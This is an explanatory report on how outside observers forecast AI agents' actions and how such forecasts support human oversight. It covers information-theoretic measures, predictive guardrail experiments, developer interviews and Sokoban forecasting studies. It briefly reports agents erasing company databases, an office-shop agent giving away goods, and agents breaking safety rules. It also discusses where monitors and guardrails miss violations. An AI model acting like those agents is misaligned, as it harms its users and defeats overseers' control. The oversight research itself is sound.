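# Predictability of AI agents to outside observers, its use in human oversight, and its cost in task reward

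## What it means for an outsider to predict an agent

The predictability of an AI agent is how accurately an outsider can forecast what it will do. The outsider may be a person supervising a robot, or a second AI model that reads a record of the agent's past actions and assigns probabilities to the next one. Good forecasts let people work near a machine without surprises and let a supervisor step in before a harmful action.

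Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the reward usually doesn't depend on how predictable the agent's behaviour is. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) write in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* that many algorithms are also designed to push agents towards random actions so that they explore more. Some researchers have therefore tried to train agents that outsiders can predict more easily, and a central question is how much less task reward these agents collect.

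### A robot at a junction

An *agent* is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses actions in pursuit of a task. For example, a hospital robot carries parcels from a storeroom to a ward, and halfway there it reaches a junction where both corridors lead to the ward. The robot's *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. At the junction, it turns left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time. Each delivery earns reward, and faster deliveries earn more. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, such as one day's deliveries. Designers often give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that comes $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

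A *forecaster* is a person or model outside the agent that predicts the agent's future actions or states from specified information. For example, a nurse might want to predict the agent's route so she knows which corridor to keep clear. Her accuracy depends on what she can see, such as a log of past trips or a live camera picture, and on her *horizon*, the number of steps ahead she must predict.

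Predictability also depends on what the observer is trying to forecast. Suppose the robot always tries to turn left but finds the fire door locked on one day in ten. Its next action is certain, but its next state, the place where it will be a moment later, is not. Or suppose the hospital forbids the robot to enter the drug store, and neither corridor passes it. Then someone who cannot guess the turn can still be sure that the robot will stay out of the drug store. The full path determines whether such an event happens, so the event is never more uncertain than the path and is often much less uncertain. Jarne Ornia and colleagues mainly study the next state, and they count an agent as predictable if standard inference methods can easily predict its next state from its past ones. Results about states do not automatically hold for actions.

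An agent's *predictability* is how accurately a particular forecaster, with certain information, predicts a particular target over a set horizon. A predictability figure has no clear meaning without these four details.

### What a forecast costs

*Log loss* penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If the nurse gives "left" a probability of 90% and "right" 10%, her loss is 0.152 bits when the robot turns left and 3.32 bits when it turns right.

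Her average loss splits into two parts. Write $x$ for what she sees, $p(a\mid x)$ for the true frequency of action $a$ when she sees $x$, and $q(a\mid x)$ for her forecast. Adding and subtracting the same term gives

$$-\sum_a p(a\mid x)\log_2 q(a\mid x) \;=\; -\sum_a p(a\mid x)\log_2 p(a\mid x) \;+\; \sum_a p(a\mid x)\log_2 \frac{p(a\mid x)}{q(a\mid x)}.$$

The sum that contains only $p$ is the *entropy* of the action given what the forecaster sees. It is the average uncertainty that remains even when she knows the true frequencies, and no forecaster with the same information can get below it. The sum that contains the ratio $p/q$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures the forecaster's own error. It is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$.

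For the robot that turns left 90% of the time, the entropy is 0.469 bits. The rest depends on the forecast:

| Probability given to "left" | Average loss (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Forecaster's own error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.677 | 0.469 | 0.208 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.469 | 0.529 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.469 | infinite |

Log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, which is one reason it can rank forecasters differently from a count of correct guesses. A forecaster who is almost certain of "left" and names the right corridor nine times in ten scores about as badly as one who has no idea.

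Other scores have the same structure. A score is proper if a forecaster does best by reporting her honest probabilities, and *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) associates an entropy and a divergence with every such score. The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Its average is $p(1-p)$ plus $(q-p)^2$, so the 50% forecast averages 0.25, with 0.09 from the robot's randomness and 0.16 from the forecaster's error.

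The minimum loss of 0.469 bits applies only to someone with the nurse's information. Suppose the robot turns right exactly when its camera shows a bed blocking the left corridor, which happens on one day in ten. A porter who can see the corridor predicts every turn with zero loss. The nurse cannot see it, so her loss is still at least 0.469 bits, because her best possible forecast is the true probability given what she knows. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) states this as a general rule for forecasts of yes-or-no events. If the robot's right turns came from a random draw inside its software, seeing the corridor would not help the porter predict them.

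Changes in the surroundings can also make an agent harder to predict. Suppose the hospital fills up and beds block the left corridor every other day. The policy is the same, but the nurse's floor rises to 1 bit, and if she keeps saying 90% she averages 1.74 bits. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in which an agent or forecaster was trained and those in which people use it.

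An observer's uncertainty about an agent's actions adds up over longer horizons. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) notes that the log score gives the same total for several independent events whether one scores them separately or together. If an agent passes ten junctions and independently has a 90% chance of turning left and a 10% chance of turning right at each, its route therefore has 4.69 bits of entropy. The most likely route, left at every junction, occurs only 35% of the time. The *entropy rate* is the average new uncertainty per step over the long run, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues use it as a training penalty.

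### Determinism is not predictability

A robot with no randomness in its policy can still be hard to predict. The forecaster may lack the robot's inputs, as in the blocked corridor example, or she may have all the information she needs but lack the means to use it.

A simple case is a robot that goes left on odd days and right on even days. Anyone who remembers yesterday's turn can predict today's. But a forecaster who must give the same probability every day can do no better than 50%, which gives a log loss of 1 bit each time.

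Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction rules that a forecaster is able to use. The predictive $\mathcal{V}$-entropy is the lowest average log loss that any rule in the set can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(A\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](A)\right].$$

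If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, this is the ordinary entropy. A smaller set can only raise it. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) calls the difference the $\mathcal{V}$-entropy gap. The forecaster's own error comes from the limits of the rules available to her, which the gap measures, and from her failure to find the best of those rules. In the odd-and-even example, the entropy is zero, so the gap is the whole bit. When an experiment trains a model to forecast an agent, a low loss shows that the agent is predictable to that model, but a high loss alone doesn't show whether the agent is random or the forecaster is weak.

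The extreme case is a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure from cryptography that stretches a short secret key, the seed, into a long string of bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. Equivalently, no efficient algorithm that has seen all the bits so far can guess the next one noticeably better than chance. If the robot uses such a generator with a 256-bit key to choose its turn at a million junctions, the key determines every turn, so the entropy of the whole sequence is at most 256 bits, or less than 0.0003 bits per turn. Yet *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for an observer limited to efficient computation, the entropy of a generator's output is almost as large as its length. Each turn therefore has about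 1 bit of entropy for such an observer, and none for someone who holds the key.

The theorem concerns what happens as keys grow long, and it assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. Ordinary software still provides a practical example. Finzi and colleagues describe how Jax, a numerical computing library, generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. An agent that runs on Jax and "randomly" turns left 90% of the time follows a deterministic rule that almost nobody outside could exploit.

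A forecaster with a small memory is even easier to defeat, and the argument requires no unproved assumption. The robot could count upwards in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on), run the digits together, and turn left at each 1 and right at each 0. The rule is simple, but in the long run every block of digits appears in this sequence as often as it would in fair coin flips. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) cites a proof by O'Connor that sequences with this property look random to every finite-state machine, which is a device with a fixed amount of memory.

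### Legibility

Roboticists distinguish predictability from *legibility*, which is how quickly an observer can infer the agent's goal from its behaviour. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) models both mathematically and reports experiments showing that they can conflict. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) describes them as inferences in opposite directions, since predictability concerns the motion an observer expects when she knows the goal, and legibility concerns the goal she infers from the motion.

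In this model, the observer expects the agent to move efficiently. Each path $\xi$ has a cost $C[\xi]$, such as its length, and the observer gives it a probability proportional to $\exp(-C[\xi])$, so the path with the lowest cost is the most predictable. The observer infers the goal using Bayes' rule, comparing how likely the motion so far would be under each possible goal.

An invented example shows how the conflict arises. A robot is heading for one of two neighbouring doors, and the observer thinks both equally likely. She expects a robot bound for the left door to start straight ahead 80% of the time, swing wide to the left 19% of the time, and swing right 1% of the time. For the right door she expects the mirror image. If the robot starts straight ahead, an observer who knows the goal loses only 0.32 bits, but one who does not know it still gives each door 50%. If the robot swings left,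 the observer who does not know the goal can be 95% sure it is the left door, but one who already knew it was the left door loses 2.4 bits.

Dragan and Srinivasa found in user studies that a robot often has to depart from the expected path to convey its goal, but that departing too far confuses people and makes them less confident about what it is doing. They therefore limited how far their planner's paths could depart from the expected one.

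*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) measures predictability as the average log-likelihood per step of the robot's path, given its goal. This is log loss with the sign reversed, so the roboticists' notion is the one used here applied to a particular forecaster, a person who knows the goal and expects certain motions. The conflict with legibility therefore depends on the forecaster too, because someone who has watched the robot swing wide on a hundred trips to the left door will expect it to do so again.

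### Consistency, reliability and good aims

An agent is consistent if repeated runs under identical conditions come out alike. A consistent agent can still be unpredictable to an outsider. For example, a robot that reads its turns from a secret key will repeat every turn when rerun with the same key, but an outsider without the key cannot forecast the first run. Inconsistency does limit how accurately an outsider can predict an agent, because no information about the agent's surroundings can remove variation that occurs even when those surroundings stay the same.

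Reliability concerns how well and how steadily an agent does its task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides it into consistency, robustness to disturbances, predictability and safety. The paper measures outcome consistency as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ for a task with success rate $\hat{p}$, averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on every task scores 0.64, and one that always fails scores 1, the maximum. The paper uses "predictability" more narrowly than this report does, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. The forecast therefore comes from the agent rather than an outside observer, and covers only whether the agent will succeed.

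*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022), which compiles definitions of terms that an expert panel raised, ties predictability to what a system will do. It distinguishes predictability from reliability because a failure can be predictable. Harmful behavior can be predictable too. If a hospital robot enters a forbidden drug store at two o'clock every night, the hospital can predict this and lock the door in time, but the robot's predictability does not make its aims any better.

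### Predicting whether the output will be valid

*Predictable AI* is the name of a research programme with a related but different object. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines AI predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key "validity indicators" of AI systems, such as performance and safety. Its formal measure of unpredictability is

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat p\in\mathcal{F}_b}\ \mathbb{E}\left[S\big(\hat p(V_{t+h}\mid H_{\le t}),\,v\big)\right].$$

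Here $V_{t+h}$ is the validity of the outcome $h$ steps ahead and $v$ is its observed value. $H_{\le t}$ is the history so far, $S$ is a proper score, and $\mathcal{F}_b$ is a family of predictors limited to an amount $b$ of computing power, data or other resources. When $S$ is log loss, this is the $\mathcal{V}$-entropy of Xu and colleagues, with validity in place of the action.

The paper describes six imaginary self-driving systems that all perform validly 62.5% of the time. An observer can predict where two of them will fail from a single feature, either how winding the road is or how thick the fog is. Predicting the failures of another two requires both features, and the last two seem to follow no simple pattern. Although all six have the same average performance, a passenger would rather ride in a car whose failures she can predict.

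Predicting whether an agent's result will be valid differs from predicting its behaviour, and one can be fully predictable when the other is not. If a robot picks a corridor by coin flip but always delivers the parcel, nobody can predict its turn, but its validity is perfectly predictable. A robot that always turns left, into a corridor that is blocked at random on half the days, takes a perfectly predictable action with an unpredictable result. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives a good reason for predicting validity instead of behaviour, which is that people often use AI to get outputs they could not have produced themselves. The buyer of a machine-written marketing speech may want to be surprised by the words, and only needs to know in advance that they will be inoffensive and will sell the product. The drawback for supervision is that a robot that delivers its parcel by way of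 the drug store counts as valid unless somebody included the route among the indicators.

A useless system can score perfectly under this definition too. If a system always fails, the constant forecast "it will fail" is always right, and $\mathbb{Q}$ is zero. The paper therefore looks for systems whose validity nobody can improve without reducing predictability, or the reverse. When the trade-off is between task reward and the predictability of behaviour, the corresponding set is the *return–predictability frontier*, which contains the policies whose return and predictability can each rise only if the other falls.

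## How forecasts of an agent's actions help human oversight

Giving up task reward for predictability makes sense only if someone can use the forecasts. A supervisor who can predict an agent's next action has a chance to stop it, and if she knows what the agent normally does, she can notice when it does something else. Forecasts also affect how much she can trust tests she ran before deploying the agent.

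### Stopping an action before it happens

When a coding agent edits the wrong file, its user loses a few minutes, but an agent that erases a company's database can do much more harm. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites such erasures by an agent from the software company Replit. Reviewing the log afterwards doesn't restore the data, so the warning has to come early enough for someone to act on it. If a supervisor needs a minute to read a warning and the agent acts every ten seconds, she needs forecasts at least six actions ahead.

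Designers can shorten that horizon by making the agent propose each action and wait for approval. The supervisor then knows the next action and only has to forecast what will follow from it.

The stakes determine how good the forecast must be. Suppose erasing the wrong database would cost \$100,000, and pausing to check costs \$10 and always catches the mistake. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a mistake exceeds 10/100,000, or 0.01%. The supervisor therefore needs a forecaster that can tell a 0.001% risk from a 0.1% risk, and one with a high rate of correct guesses may not be able to.

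### The review load

Supervisors can also use forecasts to decide what to review, by checking the actions the forecaster got wrong. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and its supervisor has time to review 100. If the forecaster is right 99% of the time, it gets about 100 actions wrong, and she can review them all. At 90%, it gets about 1,000 wrong, and she can review only a tenth of them.

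Now suppose that ten of the day's actions are harmful and that all ten surprise the forecaster:

| Where she picks her 100 actions | Actions to pick from | Harmful actions she finds, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the log | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Surprises of a forecaster that is right 90% of the time | 1,000 | 1 |
| Surprises of a forecaster that is right 99% of the time | 100 | 10 |

Even with the better forecaster, 90 of her 100 alarms are false. The example also assumes that harmful actions are surprising, which may not be true. A forecaster trained on the agent's logs will predict a harmful action that the agent takes every day, so that action raises no alarm. The supervisor therefore needs an alert when the forecaster predicts a forbidden action, as well as when the agent departs from the forecast. Harmful actions can also be so rare that failing to predict them barely affects a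 forecaster's average accuracy.

Forecasting broad kinds of action, such as emailing a customer, produces fewer alarms than forecasting the exact wording, but it misses differences within each kind, such as what the email promises.

If the forecaster gives probabilities, a supervisor with 1,000 surprises to review can start with the actions that had the highest log loss, or with those that could do the most damage, instead of picking at random. Log loss can be computed only after the agent acts, but she can compute the forecast's entropy beforehand and use it to decide when to watch. For example, she might watch the agent while it moves a database and leave it alone while it renames files.

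Human overseers can rarely read everything that agents write. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. To answer this simple question, the agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Passi and Singh also observed a biology laboratory that tests agents on data about walking fruit flies. The lead researcher there could check an analysis much more quickly because he knew what a correct one should look like. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the lines for the two front legs did not alternate on a plot, he knew that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

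Better forecasts may also make people complacent. Passi and Singh argue that complacency can make an agent that usually works correctly harder to oversee than an unreliable one. If so, the supervisor with 100 alarms a day may find fewer than ten harmful actions after getting used to finding nothing.

### Relying on tests made before deployment

Testing an agent before deployment involves a very long-range forecast, in which the tester sees how the agent behaves in some situations and expects it to behave similarly in others. If outsiders can predict the agent from a few features of its situation, they can vary those features in tests and extrapolate from the results. But if its behaviour depends on details that nobody has identified, a good result is little evidence of how it will behave in other situations.

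Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the European Union's AI Act rests on an unstated assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, and that this assumption is less sound for agents. They recount how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. Months later, with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system was then deployed at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost over \$1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how a forecast based on a successful trial can fail under distribution shift.

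### An experiment with predictive guardrails

A guardrail is software that checks an agent's actions against safety rules, and a predictive guardrail also checks what the actions are likely to lead to. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested predictive guardrails on agents built from large language models. The forecaster, also a language model, read the task history, the safety rules and the agent's proposed action, and judged whether the action would lead to a violation. No human supervisor took part, so the study bears on human oversight indirectly, through the quality of the forecasts and the effects of acting on them.

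Each agent worked in three settings. In the first, it had no forecaster. In the second, it could consult the forecaster about a proposed action and then choose freely what to do. In the third, a gate checked every eligible action before it took effect. If an action looked too risky, the gate blocked it, prompted the agent for a revised action and checked that too.

Four models acted in two simulated environments. HarnessAudit has digital office work with rules about tools, data and information flow, and IS-Bench has household tasks. The same model was usually both agent and forecaster. Each table cell gives the score with no forecaster, with an optional one and with the gate. "Safe success" is the percentage of household runs in which the agent completed the task and demonstrably passed the safety checks.

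| Acting model | Office: safety adherence (0–100) | Office: task completion (0–100) | Household: task success (%) | Household: safe success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
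| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

In the office tasks, the gate raised safety adherence by 2.7 to 10.1 points for all four models. Task completion fell by 8.4 points for GLM-5.3-Flash and 4.7 for GPT-5.6-Terra, and changed little for the other two. In the household tasks, the gate raised safe success only for Gemini-3.7-Flash. The other three did worse, some slightly and some clearly. The optional forecaster lowered safety adherence for two of the four models in the office tasks.

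Some of these differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the optional forecaster in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when the forecaster was available. Either having the option changed its behaviour or the scores vary by several points between runs. The gate's gains in the office tasks are larger and more consistent, but it used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per office task as working without a forecaster, and about 3.2 times as many per household task.

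Zhao and colleagues also tried two other forecasters, Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with Qwen3.5-27B as the agent. The gate again raised safety adherence in the office tasks, by 2.7 and 3.7 points respectively, and the optional forecaster again lowered it.

In a separate test of the forecasts, seven models read the beginnings of recorded runs and predicted whether a particular action would break a rule. Horizon 1 was the action the agent had just proposed, horizon 2 was the next action, and so on, up to horizon 6 in the office tasks and horizon 3 in the household tasks. Each forecast covered only one action, so a forecast at horizon 3 did not cover the two actions before it.

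For several models, overall accuracy stayed fairly steady at longer horizons while *recall*, the share of actual violations that the forecaster catches, fell sharply after horizon 1. The models also became worse at naming the rule at stake. The decline was uneven, and some household scores recovered at later horizons. Accuracy can hide a drop in recall because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 break a rule, a forecaster that labels every action safe has 95% accuracy but zero recall.

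Zhao and colleagues then replaced the forecast explanations given to Qwen3.5-27B with unrelated text. The model's safety adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, and its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The gate still had the forecaster's original verdicts, so the result shows only that the agent could break fewer rules without a meaningful explanation. The same change lowered both scores for Gemini-3.7-Flash.

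Reversing the verdicts as well gave Qwen3.5-27B a safety adherence of 90.1 and a task completion of 13.7. An agent that completes few tasks has few chances to break a rule, so it can score high on safety even with a forecaster designed to be wrong.

They also replaced the forecast with the real result of the proposed action, obtained by running it in a separate copy of the environment. This raised safety adherence from 72.2 to 82.4 for Gemini-3.7-Flash but barely changed it for Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. All three agents still broke rules, since checking one action at a time does not prevent problems that build up over several actions.

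In one household run, a gate failed even though the forecaster had identified the danger. The agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the forecaster advised switching off the strip, but the simulation did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecaster put the risk at 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check. If we read the score as a probability, a threshold of 0.7 makes sense only when the harm is about 1.4 times as bad as a pause.

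### How developers oversee agents

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced software developers who used agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before a task, planning the task with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They talked most about reviewing results and rarely watched an agent in real time. The researchers suggest that this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

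Many of the developers took shortcuts when reviewing. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. A plan used this way is the agent's forecast of its own actions, and it is accurate only to the extent that the agent follows it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language. One developer, by contrast, read and approved every line.

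The developers also used rough forecasts, though they didn't call them that. Several treated an unusually long run or conversation as a sign that the agent had gone wrong. Checking for unexpected length takes little effort, but it misses an agent that does the wrong thing at its usual speed.

The interviews covered a small sample, mostly heavy users at well-funded companies, so they cannot show how common these habits are. They do suggest that developers would not use a forecasting tool that needs constant watching, at least for small tasks. A tool that held back a few risky actions, or marked the surprising parts of a long code change, would better fit how the interviewed developers already worked.

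### Oversight arranged in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that supervisors of agents should do more of their work before the agent starts. Approving every action would remove the benefit of delegating, and reviewing general patterns afterwards comes too late to prevent some harms. They propose that the supervisor write a "normative agenda" setting out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh, and when it must hand control back to a person. After each round, the supervisor inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda for the next one.

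Forecasts matter most for the handover conditions. Baum and colleagues suggest triggers such as high uncertainty, a novel situation, high stakes and gradual drift in behaviour. Software can detect novelty or drift only by comparing the agent with some expectation. The supervisor also can't write useful limits without anticipating what the agent might do, and the paper suggests trying out draft agendas on simulated runs.

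The main example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It declines meetings for good reasons, such as a full calendar, but over a week most of the refusals go to students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader considers mentoring students important and would object to the pattern, though she could defend each refusal.

A forecaster that scores one action at a time would miss gradual drift. Suppose it expects 30% of refusals to go to students. Each such refusal then has a surprisal of only 1.74 bits, which is not unusual. But suppose 30 of the week's 50 refusals go to students, when the forecaster expected 15. If the refusals are independent, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{50 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 3.2$, so the count is more than four standard deviations above the expected number. To catch such drift, the supervisor needs forecasts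 of totals as well as of single actions.

Baum and colleagues argue for their proposal on philosophical grounds and do not test it. They present it as a complement to live intervention, which the handover conditions trigger when needed. The developers' habit of setting limits and agreeing on plans beforehand resembles part of the proposal, but several of them felt they had little control over what the agent then did.

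### The objection from superior ability

There is an argument that forecasting must fail for the agents that most need oversight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed it under the name "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on a website about AI alignment, gives the key step using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The argument runs as follows:

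1. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue, by making the predicted moves herself.
2. Some agents are, or will be, better at their tasks than the people who oversee them.
3. An overseer therefore cannot predict all of such an agent's actions, and those she misses include some that make it better than her.
4. Oversight that relies on predicting each action therefore breaks down for these agents.

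A reviewer who can predict most of an agent's actions can flag the ones that surprise her, but this helps only if she can judge them. A club chess player might guess nine out of ten of a master's moves and still lose because of the tenth. That move would surprise her, but she might be unable to tell whether it was brilliant or a mistake.

The argument also applies only to forecasters who are weaker than the agent. A second copy of Deep Blue, running under the same conditions, could predict the first one's moves. An overseer can use such a system to make forecasts, but she then has to trust a system as capable as the one she is overseeing.

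Yudkowsky's argument allows stronger agents to be predictable in some respects. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, as a program becomes more intelligent, we grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves but knew that it would try to win. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky, gives the example of a passenger being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city, who cannot guess the turns but expects to arrive. This is reassuring only when the overseer knows the agent's goal and shares it, whereas Kasparov could also foresee that Deep Blue would try to win but did not share that goal.

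A common argument is that overseers don't need exact forecasts and may only need to know what kinds of action the agent will take, which limits it will respect and what side effects it will have. Arbital makes the same distinction: a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but she knows that it won't knock the board over. *Vinge's Principle*, also on Arbital, holds that an agent that builds its own successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. A person who approves a highly capable agent is in a similar position.

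Some of these broad forecasts are easy because they follow from the agent's permissions. An agent without access to the payment system cannot make payments through it. The chess program is safe largely because it can only output moves, but an agent with a web browser and a set of passwords has many more ways to cause side effects, and its overseer has to think of the relevant ones in advance. Zhao and colleagues tested forecasters on this broader task, asking them whether an action would break a listed rule, and several still missed many violations beyond the first step.

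Choosing the right categories is hard too. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the group, when it should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the final numbers passed the check, and an overseer who had forecast only the result would have seen nothing unexpected.

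## How well outsiders can forecast today's agents

An outsider can forecast what an agent will do from its past behaviour alone, from the computations inside it, or by running a copy of it in a simulated world. Researchers have compared all three methods on agents that play a puzzle game. In 2026, other researchers measured how well outsiders can forecast agents built from language models, and how much those agents vary when they repeat a task.

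### Three sources of forecasts

A forecaster can record an agent's behaviour and train a model on pairs of situations and the actions that followed, usually by minimizing log loss. The model then gives a probability for each possible action in a new situation. This method needs no access to the agent's software, but the model has to learn from examples alone how the agent chooses, and the records provide little evidence about situations unlike those they contain.

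The forecaster may also be able to look inside the agent. A neural network computes many intermediate values, called *activations*, before it acts. Some agents also search through possible moves before choosing one, and she can read the resulting plan directly. She records the activations or plan along with the agent's situation and trains her forecasting model on both. Developers can do this with their own agents, but outside researchers need an agent whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

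To forecast by simulation, an observer starts a copy of the agent in a simulation of the current situation. The copy chooses an action, the simulator works out the next situation, and the two steps repeat as far ahead as the observer wants to forecast. The observer needs the simulator as well as the agent's policy, because the policy gives an action only for a known situation and the future situations are unknown. If no simulator exists, the observer can train a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the next situation from the current situation and action. An error in the world model can put the copy in a situation that the real agent never meets, and every later forecast then starts from the wrong situation.

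### Four agents playing Sokoban

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) made what they believe is the first formal comparison of how predictable different types of reinforcement learning agent are. Their agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The character cannot pull boxes, so getting one stuck in a corner can make the level impossible to finish. The agents' moves are hard to predict because levels differ widely and can have several solutions.

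The four agents differ in whether and how they plan:

| Agent | How it chooses a move | Internal information the forecaster received |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches a learned world model with a fixed procedure, Monte Carlo tree search | The sequence of moves that the search visited most |
| Thinker | Uses a learned world model in a way that it has also learned | Every sequence it tried, with a summary of the search |
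| DRC | Has no world model, but plays better with more computation, as a planner would | Activations of its recurrent layers |
| IMPALA | Has no world model and shows no sign of planning | Activations of its last convolutional layer |

Chung and colleagues trained each agent on 25 million steps of play. They then recorded up to 50,000 further steps to train the forecasters and 10,000 to test them. Each forecaster predicted the agent's next five moves from the current position and move. A forecast counted as correct only if all five moves were right.

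With 50,000 training steps, the forecaster given only MuZero's current position and move was right 40% of the time, and access to MuZero's plan raised this to 87%. If errors at each move were independent, these figures would correspond to about 83% and 97% accuracy per move. Even with the plan, the forecast can fail because MuZero searches again at every step and may depart from the plan. Thinker's plans gave a similar gain.

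For DRC and IMPALA, access to the activations improved the forecasts only moderately. The improvement might come from something like a plan in the activations, or the activations might just describe the position in a form that is easier to learn from. Chung and colleagues did not test which explanation is correct.

The forecaster made errors on IMPALA because it had not learned the agent's rule for choosing moves well enough, not because the moves were random. All four agents always took their most probable move, the standard game has no chance events, and this version of IMPALA had no memory. So the current position completely determined IMPALA's next five moves, and the forecaster had all the information it needed to predict them.

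Chung and colleagues also painted one random empty square blue and had the forecasters predict whether the character would stand on it within five steps. They graded these forecasts by F1 score, which is high only if a forecaster catches most of the visits and raises few false alarms. Plans helped here too, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not. The blue square had no effect on reward, so these agents probably had little reason to represent it. The planning agents' world models did represent it, because the researchers had trained them to predict the whole picture as well as the parts that affect reward. A supervisor who wants warning of a side effect that the reward ignores could likewise find that an agent's activations don't help.

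For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers also trained separate world models and ran a copy of each agent in them, five steps ahead. Forecasts of both moves and events were better when based on these simulations than when based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans. The world models were so accurate that the copies behaved almost exactly like the real agents.

Chung and colleagues then made the world models worse in three ways. They shrank the network, replaced a quarter of the agent's moves with no move at all, or displayed the character up to one step from its true position. Forecasters that used plans generally lost less accuracy in predicting moves than those that used simulations. A plan shows what the agent intends even if the agent is wrong about what will happen, whereas a copy of the agent in a faulty simulation may face positions unlike any in its training and behave strangely. For predictions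 about the blue square, neither method was consistently better.

Some of the difference between plans and simulations may come from the agents, because the researchers used plans only for MuZero and Thinker and simulations only for DRC and IMPALA. Simulating MuZero and Thinker would have required a world model that stays accurate for ten steps, since the agent's copy has to plan at each of the five simulated steps. The tests with worse world models used only one trained agent of each type, and all the results come from a single game.

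### Forecasting unauthorized actions

A Sokoban agent has only a few possible moves, but a language-model agent can write any text and call tools with any inputs. Forecasters usually predict whether a language-model agent's action will be of a certain kind, such as one it isn't permitted to take.

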